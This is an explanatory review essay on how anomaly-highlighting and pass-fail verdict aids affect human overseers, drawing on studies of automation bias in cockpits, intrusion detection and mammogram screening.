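# Anomaly highlighting versus pass-fail verdicts in AI-assisted human oversight

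## Pointing and judging: the two designs and how to measure them

Human oversight of an automated system means a person examines what the system does and can stop or correct it. There is usually more material than one person can review, such as network logs, X-ray images or the commands an AI agent runs on a computer, so organisations give the overseer a tool that goes through it first. The tool can point out what looks unusual and leave the judgement to the person, or it can judge the material itself. The choice affects which errors the overseer catches and how long they keep paying attention.

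A highlighting aid marks items, places or passages for a person to examine, without judging them. A spell-checker, for example, underlines a word that is missing from its dictionary, and the writer decides whether the word is a mistake or somebody's surname. A verdict aid judges an item, for example as pass or fail, or as malicious or benign. A spam filter classes a message as junk and moves it out of the inbox, usually before the recipient has seen it.

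### How real tools differ

Most working tools fall somewhere between these two designs. To place a tool, we can ask what it shows the person, whether its signal comes in degrees, and what happens to the items it does not flag.

The output may be a place (a box drawn on an X-ray), a piece of evidence, a score or a judgement. Judgements vary in how far they go. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some used one of three aids, each of which named the fault when something broke. The first did only that, the second also listed repairs for the student to carry out, and the third made the repairs itself once the student had confirmed the plan. The tendency to follow the aid without proper checking appeared with all three. Since every aid gave a diagnosis,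 the experiment bears on how far a verdict aid should go, but it doesn't show how a tool that only points would have performed.

An evidence display shows material that bears on the question, such as quotations or instrument readings, without the tool's conclusion. Like a highlighting aid, it leaves the judgement to the person, but it selects material for relevance rather than oddity. If an expense claim includes a hotel bill for three times the usual amount, a highlighting aid marks the bill. An evidence display puts the company's travel policy and the booking confirmation next to the bill whether or not the amount is unusual, and that material can support the claim or count against it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction between aids that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and aids that explain the AI's answer or report how certain it is. *Human-AI Complementarity*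 (2025) treats evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence as separate components that a tool can show or withhold, so designers can also mix them.

Some signals are graded. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes the Conflict Probe, a US air traffic control tool that looks up to 20 minutes ahead. It displays a red number when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and a yellow one when it predicts this only for the safety margins around them. A yes/no alarm is often derived from a graded signal. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reviews detectors of computer break-ins, including two whose output rises continuously as the observed behaviour gets rarer. The operator sets a threshold, and the alarm goes off when the output exceeds it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also fewer detected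 break-ins.

A spell-checker leaves unflagged words on the page, where the writer may still read them, and a spam filter delivers unflagged messages to the inbox. In many review systems, unflagged items go through without anyone looking at them. For example, software that screens an AI coding agent's commands may block those it classes as dangerous and let the rest run.

Being unusual is also different from being harmful. Axelsson distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a user or machine as suspect and worth investigating, from signature detection, which looks for patterns defined in advance as harmful. Anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless behavior, such as an accountant working late once a year, and a patient attacker can train the detector to accept an attack as normal. Its output suits a highlighting aid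 because unusual behavior is worth examining but is a poor reason to block an action, though a designer could also turn that output into a verdict.

### A thousand items

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad, so the base rate (the share of all items that are bad) is 1%. A tool catches 9 of the 10, so its sensitivity (the share of bad items it catches) is 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 good items, or about 49.

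| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 941 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58 flagged items are bad, so the tool's precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) is about 15%, even though its error rates looked respectable.

If the tool is a verdict aid and its verdicts take effect automatically, it stops nine bad items, blocks 49 good ones and lets one bad item through. It is right on 95% of all items. (A tool that passed everything would be right on 99%.)

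If the tool is a highlighting aid, the same 58 items go to a reviewer. About five in six marks are false alarms, good items that the tool has flagged as bad, but a competent reviewer can clear those and confirm the nine bad ones by examining 58 items instead of 1,000. The last bad item is among the 942 unmarked ones. The reviewer can look for it, which the automatic arrangement does not allow. But if there is time for 100 examinations, 42 remain after the marked items, and 42 random picks from 942 have a less than 5% chance of including the bad one. The highlighting design therefore has only a small advantage on that item, unless the reviewer has their own idea of where to look.

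As bad items get rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, in which two intrusions leave about 20 traces. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events. At one in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day for two real ones. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a detector is "99% accurate", a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can do. Several systems in the review had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times the tolerable rate.

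The absence of a flag has the opposite problem. In the example, 941 of the 942 unflagged items are good, so an overseer who assumes that unflagged items are good is right 99.9% of the time. If the tool caught nothing at all, the overseer would still be right 99% of the time. Overseers will therefore learn from everyday experience to trust the absence of a flag, whether or not the tool is any good.

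### Omission and commission errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error people make once they have learned that lesson: omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite other information in front of them. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output, or lack of output, replace one's own checking.

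Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and follow a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aided students gave more correct responses over the whole session, averaging 88.67 against 83.68.

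In a follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "verify" next to every instruction on the screen. Training that explained the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors, which is a problem for any oversight scheme that relies on a reminder to "check the rest as well".

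Manzey and colleagues distinguish commission errors made by people who never look at the other information from those made by people who look at it and then discount it. In earlier experiments with the same kind of life-support task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those had not checked it properly. Few of the people who had looked at everything made the error.

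Omission errors are harder to blame on carelessness. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways they can arise with tools that only point, such as radar highlights and prompts on mammograms. If a tool is sensitive and marks a lot, a person correctly infers that an unmarked area probably has nothing in it, and searches it less. Working through false marks takes time away from the search. A person who can raise only so many alarms may start to demand stronger signs before acting on anything the tool has not marked. A true mark also loses its value when it appears in a cluster of obviously false ones, which is the "cry wolf" effect. None of these requires the person to be complacent, or even to trust the tool.

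Omission errors threaten both designs. Commission errors require advice to follow, which a verdict provides more readily than a mark does. The two designs can still overlap in use, because a reader who drops a suspicion when the tool hasn't marked that spot is treating the missing mark as a pass verdict.

### Reliance, trust and fatigue

The research literature defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, according to the summary in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Judging a design requires a stricter definition of over-reliance, in which a person follows the aid when it is wrong and therefore does worse than they would have unaided. This excludes cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone, because following the aid did not worsen their performance.

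Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the models' information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it.

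Reviewer calibration is how well a reviewer's trust in an aid matches how often the aid is right. Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring reliance from trust, since trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. For example, the students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed it where they shouldn't have. An accurate overall estimate of an aid's quality is of limited use to a reviewer who cannot tell which of its outputs are bad.

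Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts or approval requests as their number grows, was known before computers were common. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Drawing on research on industrial control rooms, Axelsson suggests that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. In the example of 1,000 items, about 85% of the alarms are false. Highlighting aids can cause alert fatigue because the reviewer is expected to look at every mark. A verdict aid that acts automatically spares the reviewer this work, but its false alarms then harm the owners of the 49 wrongly blocked items.

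### Break-even reliability

An aid that causes errors may still be worth having. Let *g* be the amount by which it raises a person's accuracy on items where the aid is right, and *l* the amount by which it lowers accuracy where the aid is wrong. If the aid is right on a share *p* of the items, the average change in accuracy is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

This is above zero when *p*(*g* + *l*) is greater than *l*, which gives the condition

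*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even reliability. An aid that adds 10 points when right and takes away 20 when wrong has to be right on more than two-thirds of the items.

A researcher can measure *g* and *l* by running the task with and without the aid and splitting the items by whether the aid was right, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does. Skitka's figures allow the same calculation. On the 88 events where the aid worked, aided students responded correctly 83.03 times and unaided students 71.85 times, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. Subtracting these from the totals shows that on the 12 events where the aid failed, aided students responded correctly 5.64 times and unaided students 11.83 times, a loss of 51.6 points. The break-even reliability is therefore 51.6 / (12.7 + 51.6), or about 80%. The aid was right on 88% of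 events, so it improved overall accuracy, by five points.

Pooled estimates are somewhat lower. Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies and put the crossover at 65% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon put it at 70%. I would not rely on either number. Only two studies in the newer analysis, both from one research group, found that an aid made people worse on average, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate. There is also little reason to expect the crossover to be constant, because *g* and *l* in the formula depend on the task and on the design of the aid.

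"Reliability" can also mislead, because it depends on whether the items a tool rightly ignores count as correct. When Rein and colleagues gave the Conflict Probe credit for every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored, its reliability was above 65%, but without that credit it was below. The tool in the example of 1,000 items is 95% correct if the 941 good items it left alone count, and about 15% correct if they do not.

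It is safer to apply the formula to flags and silences separately. A flag in that example is right about 15% of the time, so acting on flags helps on balance only if *g* is more than five times *l*. That accuracy can be acceptable in a highlighting aid, because a false mark makes the reviewer take an extra look but seldom leads to a wrong decision. However, *g* is probably smaller for highlighting too, because the reviewer still has to judge the case. A verdict raises both *g* and *l*, and experiments are needed to find out which it raises more. When pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft, for instance, the aid that went further towards a decision did more damage when it was wrong.

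### The argument about lost information

The theoretical argument for showing people the evidence is that a tool computes its verdict from that evidence, so the verdict cannot contain more information. Anyone with the evidence could in principle repeat the computation, but nobody can recover the evidence from the word "fail". The statistician David Blackwell generalized this idea. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts his result, a more informative signal allows better decisions for any objective, and a garbled version of the signal is uniformly worse. A pass-fail threshold garbles the signal because it hides differences between scores. If a tool scores items from 0 to 100 and fails everything above 70, the reviewer sees the same "fail" for a 71 and a 99, and the same "pass" for a 69 and a 2.

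A highlighting tool also computes its marks from the evidence, and a mark alone carries as little information as a verdict. Highlighting has the advantage only because the person still has the item and can examine it. A verdict loses information only when it replaces the item and the evidence instead of accompanying them, especially when unflagged items pass without anyone looking at them.

The theorem also assumes a decision-maker who can use any amount of information effortlessly, which overseers can't do. A reviewer with thirty seconds and forty pages of logs may well decide better from a verdict than from the logs. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models an adviser whose sole aim is to help a person with limited attention, and finds that the adviser may do best to withhold some information so that the person concentrates on what matters most. But when there are only two possible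 states of the world, full information is always best, because there is no second issue to distract the person. This exception counts against verdicts when the overseer only has to judge whether something is good or bad, but it doesn't apply when the overseer also has to tell an accident from an attack.

Advice can also do harm by reducing how much effort people put in. In the model of *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), people see the AI's advice and then choose how much to find out for themselves, which can make their decisions worse. They may be content with this because they saved effort, but the people who depend on their decisions don't share that benefit.

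Reviewers may double count evidence when a tool's verdict rests on clues they already have. Suppose a reviewer has 20 equally informative clues about an item and, using them well, is right 84.1% of the time. A tool bases its verdict on five clues, four of which the reviewer already has. In Kong and colleagues' model, a reviewer who allows for the overlap gains one new clue and rises to 84.7%, while one who treats the verdict as an independent opinion counts four clues twice and falls to 83.5%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who ignore overlap still gain from any aid as long as less than half of its evidence duplicates theirs. Beyond that point, a weak aid makes them worse. The model does not specify the format of the advice, but a mark at least shows the reviewer which clue the tool has picked up, which a bare "fail" does not.

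### What a person can add

A person who makes the same errors as the tool can never correct it. Kong and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who has any evidence the tool lacks achieves complementarity with it, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone.

Real people also have to know when to overrule the tool. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider the case where the tool is more accurate than the person and the final decision follows both whenever they agree. They prove that the pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it.

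Of the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues examined, three showed complementarity. In one that did not, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists kept their own reading against the AI's 440 times, and the AI was right in 238 of those cases. Endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions were much better at deciding when to overrule their AI. They overruled it 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. With the AI, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

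Deferring more often is no substitute for being able to tell right advice from wrong. The model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates people who lack this ability from people who take too little advice. In the model, even poor judges of advice improve by accepting more of it from a tool that is better than they are. But someone who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the tool. In the example of 1,000 items, the reviewer would contribute by clearing the 49 false alarms and finding the tenth bad item, and a reviewer who relies on the same clues as the tool will do neither.

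## Pilots in icing: a display of the aircraft's state or an instruction

Ice on an aircraft changes how it flies, and pilots find the change hard to sense. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research project to build an aid that would detect the change. The paper cites the 1994 accident near Roselawn, Indiana, in which an airliner rolled out of control in icing conditions. The flight recorder logged 96 measurements that later helped investigators find the cause, but the crew could not use them in flight. In the project's survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 respondents said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. That works only if the pilot already suspects ice and can see the surface it is on, and the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, is often out of sight.

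The location of the ice affects how a pilot should recover from a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose. A tailplane stall requires nearly the opposite, pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps.

### The icing experiment

As part of the project, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how much such an aid should show the pilot. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group had no aid. The status group's display showed where the ice was, and the pilots decided how to respond. The command group's display recommended the response.

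Every pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe and controls, so the pilots had physical evidence to compare with the displays. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tailplane, and four involved no ice. Pilots with a display received right information 70% of the time and wrong information the rest of the time. The experimenters also varied how familiar the type of icing was (tailplane ice was presumably the unfamiliar type), when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on. They measured how well the pilots handled the icing, including how often the aircraft stalled.

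Both displays helped when they were accurate. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The report does not give separate figures for each display, but inaccurate information was most harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. On these figures, an aid would have to be accurate about 83% of the time to match having no aid. At 70%, pilots using it would stall in about 39% of cases.

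According to Manzey and colleagues, performance fell mainly because pilots followed the aid even though the shaking contradicted it. A wrong status display can mislead just as a wrong command can, since a pilot who believes the ice is on the wing will choose the recovery for a wing stall. But that pilot still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as expected. A command display removes that step. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

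Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on command-and-control decisions. One aid only organised information, and three others supported the decision to different degrees. Wrong advice lowered accuracy with all of them, most of all when the aid named a single best option.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are the safer choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, where responding quickly may justify some wrong responses, and a status display where a wrong action would have severe consequences or there is more time. This advice is hard to apply to the icing case it came from, because a stall on approach is urgent and the wrong recovery could be fatal.

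### One route or all the possible routes

An aid can also show people their options without choosing one. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested this at Delft University of Technology with eight helicopter pilots. The pilots flew simulated courses around areas of bad weather and had to reach each target by the shortest safe route, with limited reserve fuel for detours.

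The pilots used three navigation displays. The baseline display was a map of the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory display added one recommended route. The constraint-based display instead shaded every point where the pilot could turn once and reach the target without entering the weather. Ellipses on the map showed how many kilometres each turning point would add to the route.

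The advisory and constraint-based displays ran on the same algorithm and therefore shared its limitations. The algorithm considered only routes with one turn, so on one course it missed a shorter route through a gap between two weather areas. On the other course, it ignored a new area of bad weather that appeared partway through, though pilots could see on the map that the recommended route ran through it.

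Each pilot flew both courses with each display, which gave 16 of these off-nominal situations per display. With the advisory display, pilots chose the best solution in 6 of the 16. The paper's abstract puts the baseline and constraint-based displays at 14 of 16 each. (The significance tests in the paper fit 16 and 15 better, so the real difference may be slightly larger.)

The displays differed most clearly in whether pilots found the gap between the weather areas. All eight pilots found it with the plain map and seven found it with the constraint-based display, but only two found it with the advisory display. When new weather appeared, four pilots with the advisory display chose the shorter way round. The other four went round on the side the advice had favoured, even though they could see that the advice was wrong. The difference between displays in this second situation was not statistically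 significant after Friesen and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

Because the two aids shared an algorithm, comparing them separates the effect of a faulty calculation from the effect of how a display presents it. The shading on the constraint-based display also led around both weather areas, but pilots still saw the gap. But the constraint-based display did no better than the plain map, and pilots complained that it was hard to learn and took a lot of work to use. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against recommending a single route than for adding information.

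The bad decisions made pilots fly farther and sometimes use more fuel, but nobody followed a flawed route into bad weather. Friesen and colleagues left one pilot out of the fuel analysis. When new weather appeared, three of the remaining seven ran out of fuel with the advisory display on a leg they had expected to finish, compared with one with the constraint-based display and none with the plain map. That difference was not statistically significant either. On the course without new weather, the advisory display was the most useful for planning. Pilots using it never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course, but they did so four times with the plain map and five times with the constraint-based display.

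### Why pilots preferred the worse aid

The pilots still liked the advisory display best. Their ratings of the three displays did not differ significantly in ordinary conditions, but they rated the advisory display highest when new weather appeared and its recommended route was visibly wrong. Friesen and colleagues had expected pilots to prefer the constraint-based display in those situations.

They offer two explanations. The first is that flying a helicopter by hand takes a lot of attention, so pilots welcome a ready-made route even if they have to change it. The second is that most pilots did not know they had chosen badly. A pilot who flies around both weather areas and arrives safely gets no sign that there was a shorter way through the middle. For the same reason, the pilots could rate their awareness highly while missing the most useful fact about the situation.

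In Skitka's flight-task experiment, the students who believed most strongly that the monitoring aid made them more accurate tended to make more omission and commission errors. An organisation that chooses between oversight tools by asking reviewers which one they like could easily pick the less effective one.

Skitka checked whether the aid freed students for other work, which might make it reasonable to accept some errors from it. Students with the aid did no better at the tracking part of the task than those without it, and they reported putting in as much effort.

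### Professional pilots and accountability

Professionals might be more careful than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave similar opportunities for error to pilots trained on cockpits with electronic displays. They tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. A later analysis found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Feeling accountable may not have caused the difference, because careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

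Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find out whether overseers checked the evidence. A record of what they opened or looked at would be better.

Seeing an aid fail seems to do more to make people check its output than a sense of responsibility does. In the earlier life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnosis without checking it properly. Organisations could include wrong outputs in training, though the effect may fade if the aid then works well for months.

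### More automation, better routine work and worse failures

Researchers say that status displays and command displays differ in their degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. The work has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it covers more of these stages or does more within one of them.

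In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies.

For each study, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51) but worse performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again (−0.34). It also went with a somewhat lower workload and a poorer grasp of what the system was doing.

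The meta-analysis also examined where the trouble begins, using six studies that compared aids on either side of the line between analysing information and selecting an action. The same line separates the status display from the command display. Among these studies, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure appears to rest on only two of the six, both from the same Berlin research group, so it is probably weaker support for keeping aids on the information side than it looks. The icing experiment counted only towards the figure for routine performance.

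A breakdown also differs from wrong advice. When an aid stops working, the person usually knows and has to remember how to do the job, but a person given wrong advice first has to notice that it is wrong. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, participants had trouble resuming manual control only with the most automated aid but followed wrong diagnoses with all three, which suggests that the two problems don't always occur together. Overseers of AI systems will probably encounter wrong advice more often than breakdowns, so the icing experiment is closer to their situation than the breakdown studies are.

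An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), reviewed by Manzey and colleagues, points the other way. It compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator objected. People using the more automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better after a breakdown. Manzey and colleagues suspect that practice and differences in time pressure contributed, because the operators had a fixed interval in which to object. The deadline may have prompted them to check.

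Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) pose a sharper challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, where the operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not worsen the operators' handling of failures, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

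Wickens and colleagues reply that the support system never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and a working aid might well help people deal with that. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in failures, and it had only eight crews per condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. These are good reasons to doubt that the study refutes the model, but they don't establish that the model holds for experts, because most of the 18 studies behind it tested students. Wickens and colleagues accept that its application to real workplaces is still an open question.

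### How far the cockpit evidence reaches

Of the two experiments that compare displays most directly, one had 9 pilots per group and the other had 8 pilots in total. Their main results, that accurate aids help and inaccurate ones hurt, are large enough to take seriously, and the same pattern appears in fact-checking. The exact percentages could easily change in a larger sample.

The aids were also wrong far more often than certified aircraft equipment is. This exaggerates the overall harm of a command display, since an aid that is right 99.9% of the time is well past break-even. It may also understate the harm from each failure, because pilots who see several wrong displays in one session have more reason to be suspicious than pilots whose equipment has worked for years.

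In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw reviewed 46 accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or an alert did not help the crew enough. The failures ranged from not detecting the hazard to not helping the crew understand it, choose an action or carry it out. The sample leaves out flights on which alerts prevented an accident, so it cannot give a success rate. But the range of failures suggests that better recommendations from alerts would address only some of them.

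The icing results are hard to apply to highlighting aids, mainly because the status display named a condition, such as ice on the tailplane, which made it a judgement and not a highlight. The experiment therefore compared a verdict about the aircraft's state with a verdict about what to do. The pilots also had only one aircraft to assess, so the experiment could not show whether people neglect items that an aid leaves unmarked.

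The cockpit that Bragg and colleagues were designing included an aid closer to highlighting. A strip across the pilot's forward view would light up when icing began and extend around the affected instrument reading to draw the pilot's eye there. Sarter and Schroeder's comparison had no group with only the strip.

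## Mammograms and baggage X-rays: marks on an image

Radiologists who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms) and officers who check luggage at airports both look through thousands of images for the few that show something harmful. Screening is a better test of highlighting aids than a cockpit is, because most images carry no mark and researchers can count what people miss in those images.

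Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas in a medical image for the reader to examine. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that US regulators have allowed it in mammography since 1998, and that its use with US digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

The benefits did not keep up with this growth. In a 2011 study of 1.6 million US mammograms, reported by the trade journalist David Yeager, the software raised the false-alarm rate without finding more cancers. In Britain, 50 professional readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, the marks had no net effect on detection.

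Marks on an image can have an average effect of zero even when they help some people and hinder others. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reviews three decades of research on visual cues and cites work by Alberdi and colleagues in which marks helped the weaker readers of mammograms and made the stronger ones worse.

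Low precision is probably another reason. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes an early study in which the software marked 40 of 49 cancers, about as many as the radiologist found unaided. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of its marks, but cancer detection still rose by 19.5%, so marks that are nearly always wrong can help readers who keep examining them.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer.

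People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They may become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a condition with rare targets (1–30% of images) against one with common targets (40–60%).

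People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not differ reliably between the conditions. The amount of evidence they demanded rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which suggests the true figure is somewhat lower. Kunar adds that people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare.

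Demanding more evidence is sensible up to a point, because a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer when cancers are rare. But demanding too much means missing more cancers, and missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test.

Feedback after every image makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that a clear image was clear, which teaches people to expect no targets. Summaries at the end of a block of images had no such effect, though the evidence for this comes from a single publication. Most working screeners get little immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the problem. A designer who confirms each correct "pass" to encourage reviewers could still make them less likely to catch the next bad item.

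### Unmarked images

An aid that works splits the images into two groups with different base rates. In Kunar's experiments, 100 of every 1,000 mammograms contained a cancer, and a simulated aid drew a red box on 305 of them. Of the boxed images, 80 contained a cancer (26%), though in 20 of these the box was in the wrong place. Of the 695 images without a box, 20 contained a cancer (3%). If people demand more evidence when cancers are rarer, they should demand the most for the images without a box.

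The results fit this explanation. People missed cancers most often when the image had no box, less often when the box was in the wrong place, and least often when it was on the cancer. This order doesn't show that the aid did harm, because people might have missed the unmarked cancers anyway. But Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when the aid failed to mark them than when there was no aid, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

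*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) cites studies in which clinicians also missed more cancers that the software had left unmarked. But in the paper's own experiment, none of the six versions of an aid significantly changed the total number of misses compared with no aid. An aid can change which cancers people miss without changing the total, so an organisation that tracks only the total won't notice.

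### Showing the marks after the reader's own search

One remedy is to let readers search the image before they see any marks. The US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for computer-aided detection in mammography, as *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* notes. Kunar tested this order in two experiments with students who had no medical training. The students learned to recognise four cancers, which Kunar had pasted into healthy mammograms, and then judged 1,000 images with each version of the aid.

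The first experiment, with 19 students in the analysis, compared boxes that appeared with the image to boxes that students could request after giving a first answer. Students requested the boxes on only 34% of images, and not reliably more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers with boxes on request, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared with the image, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Help on request works only if people know when they need it, and someone who has overlooked a cancer has no reason to ask.

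In the second experiment, 20 students always saw the boxes after their first answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, and the false alarm rate did not change significantly. The improvement came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place. On images where the box was right, delaying it raised misses from 6% to 11%, perhaps because some students stuck to their first answer.

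It is less clear that the students found more cancers by looking. Their second answer took half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, which is hardly enough time to search the image again. Kunar thinks they probably took the box as a sign that they had missed something. The students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so one who accepted a box on healthy tissue was scored as correct if there was a cancer elsewhere. In a clinic, the patient would at least be called back for more tests. A reviewer who rejects a computer command for the wrong reason also stops it, but may then fix the wrong thing.

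The case for delay also gets weaker as the aid gets better. Suppose an aid marks nine in ten cancers correctly, and delaying its marks still lowers detection of those cancers by five percentage points. Delay would then have to raise detection of the remaining tenth by more than 45 points to be worthwhile.

Kunar discusses another objection, based on an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues. Readers who knew that marks would follow looked at less of the image on their first search than readers without an aid. Kunar's students did better overall despite any such effect. But they had judged thousands of images in a laboratory, and a radiologist who has used the same software for years may rely on it more.

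### Wording, accuracy figures and graded marks

Patterson and Kunar replaced the box with a message next to the image, so the aid gave a verdict instead of highlighting an area. They divided 152 students into four groups. Two groups saw a message only on suspicious images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on all other images. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The aid was correct on two-thirds of the images with cancer and two-thirds of the healthy ones.

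Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and no message on the others missed the fewest, and false alarms did not differ between the groups. An explicit all-clear seems to discourage searching more than the absence of a warning does.

The softer wording narrowed the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers but did not reduce misses overall. In one group, students missed more cancers when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message, a result Patterson and Kunar could not explain. The ranking of the four versions is tentative because each group had fewer than 40 students and there was no unaided group.

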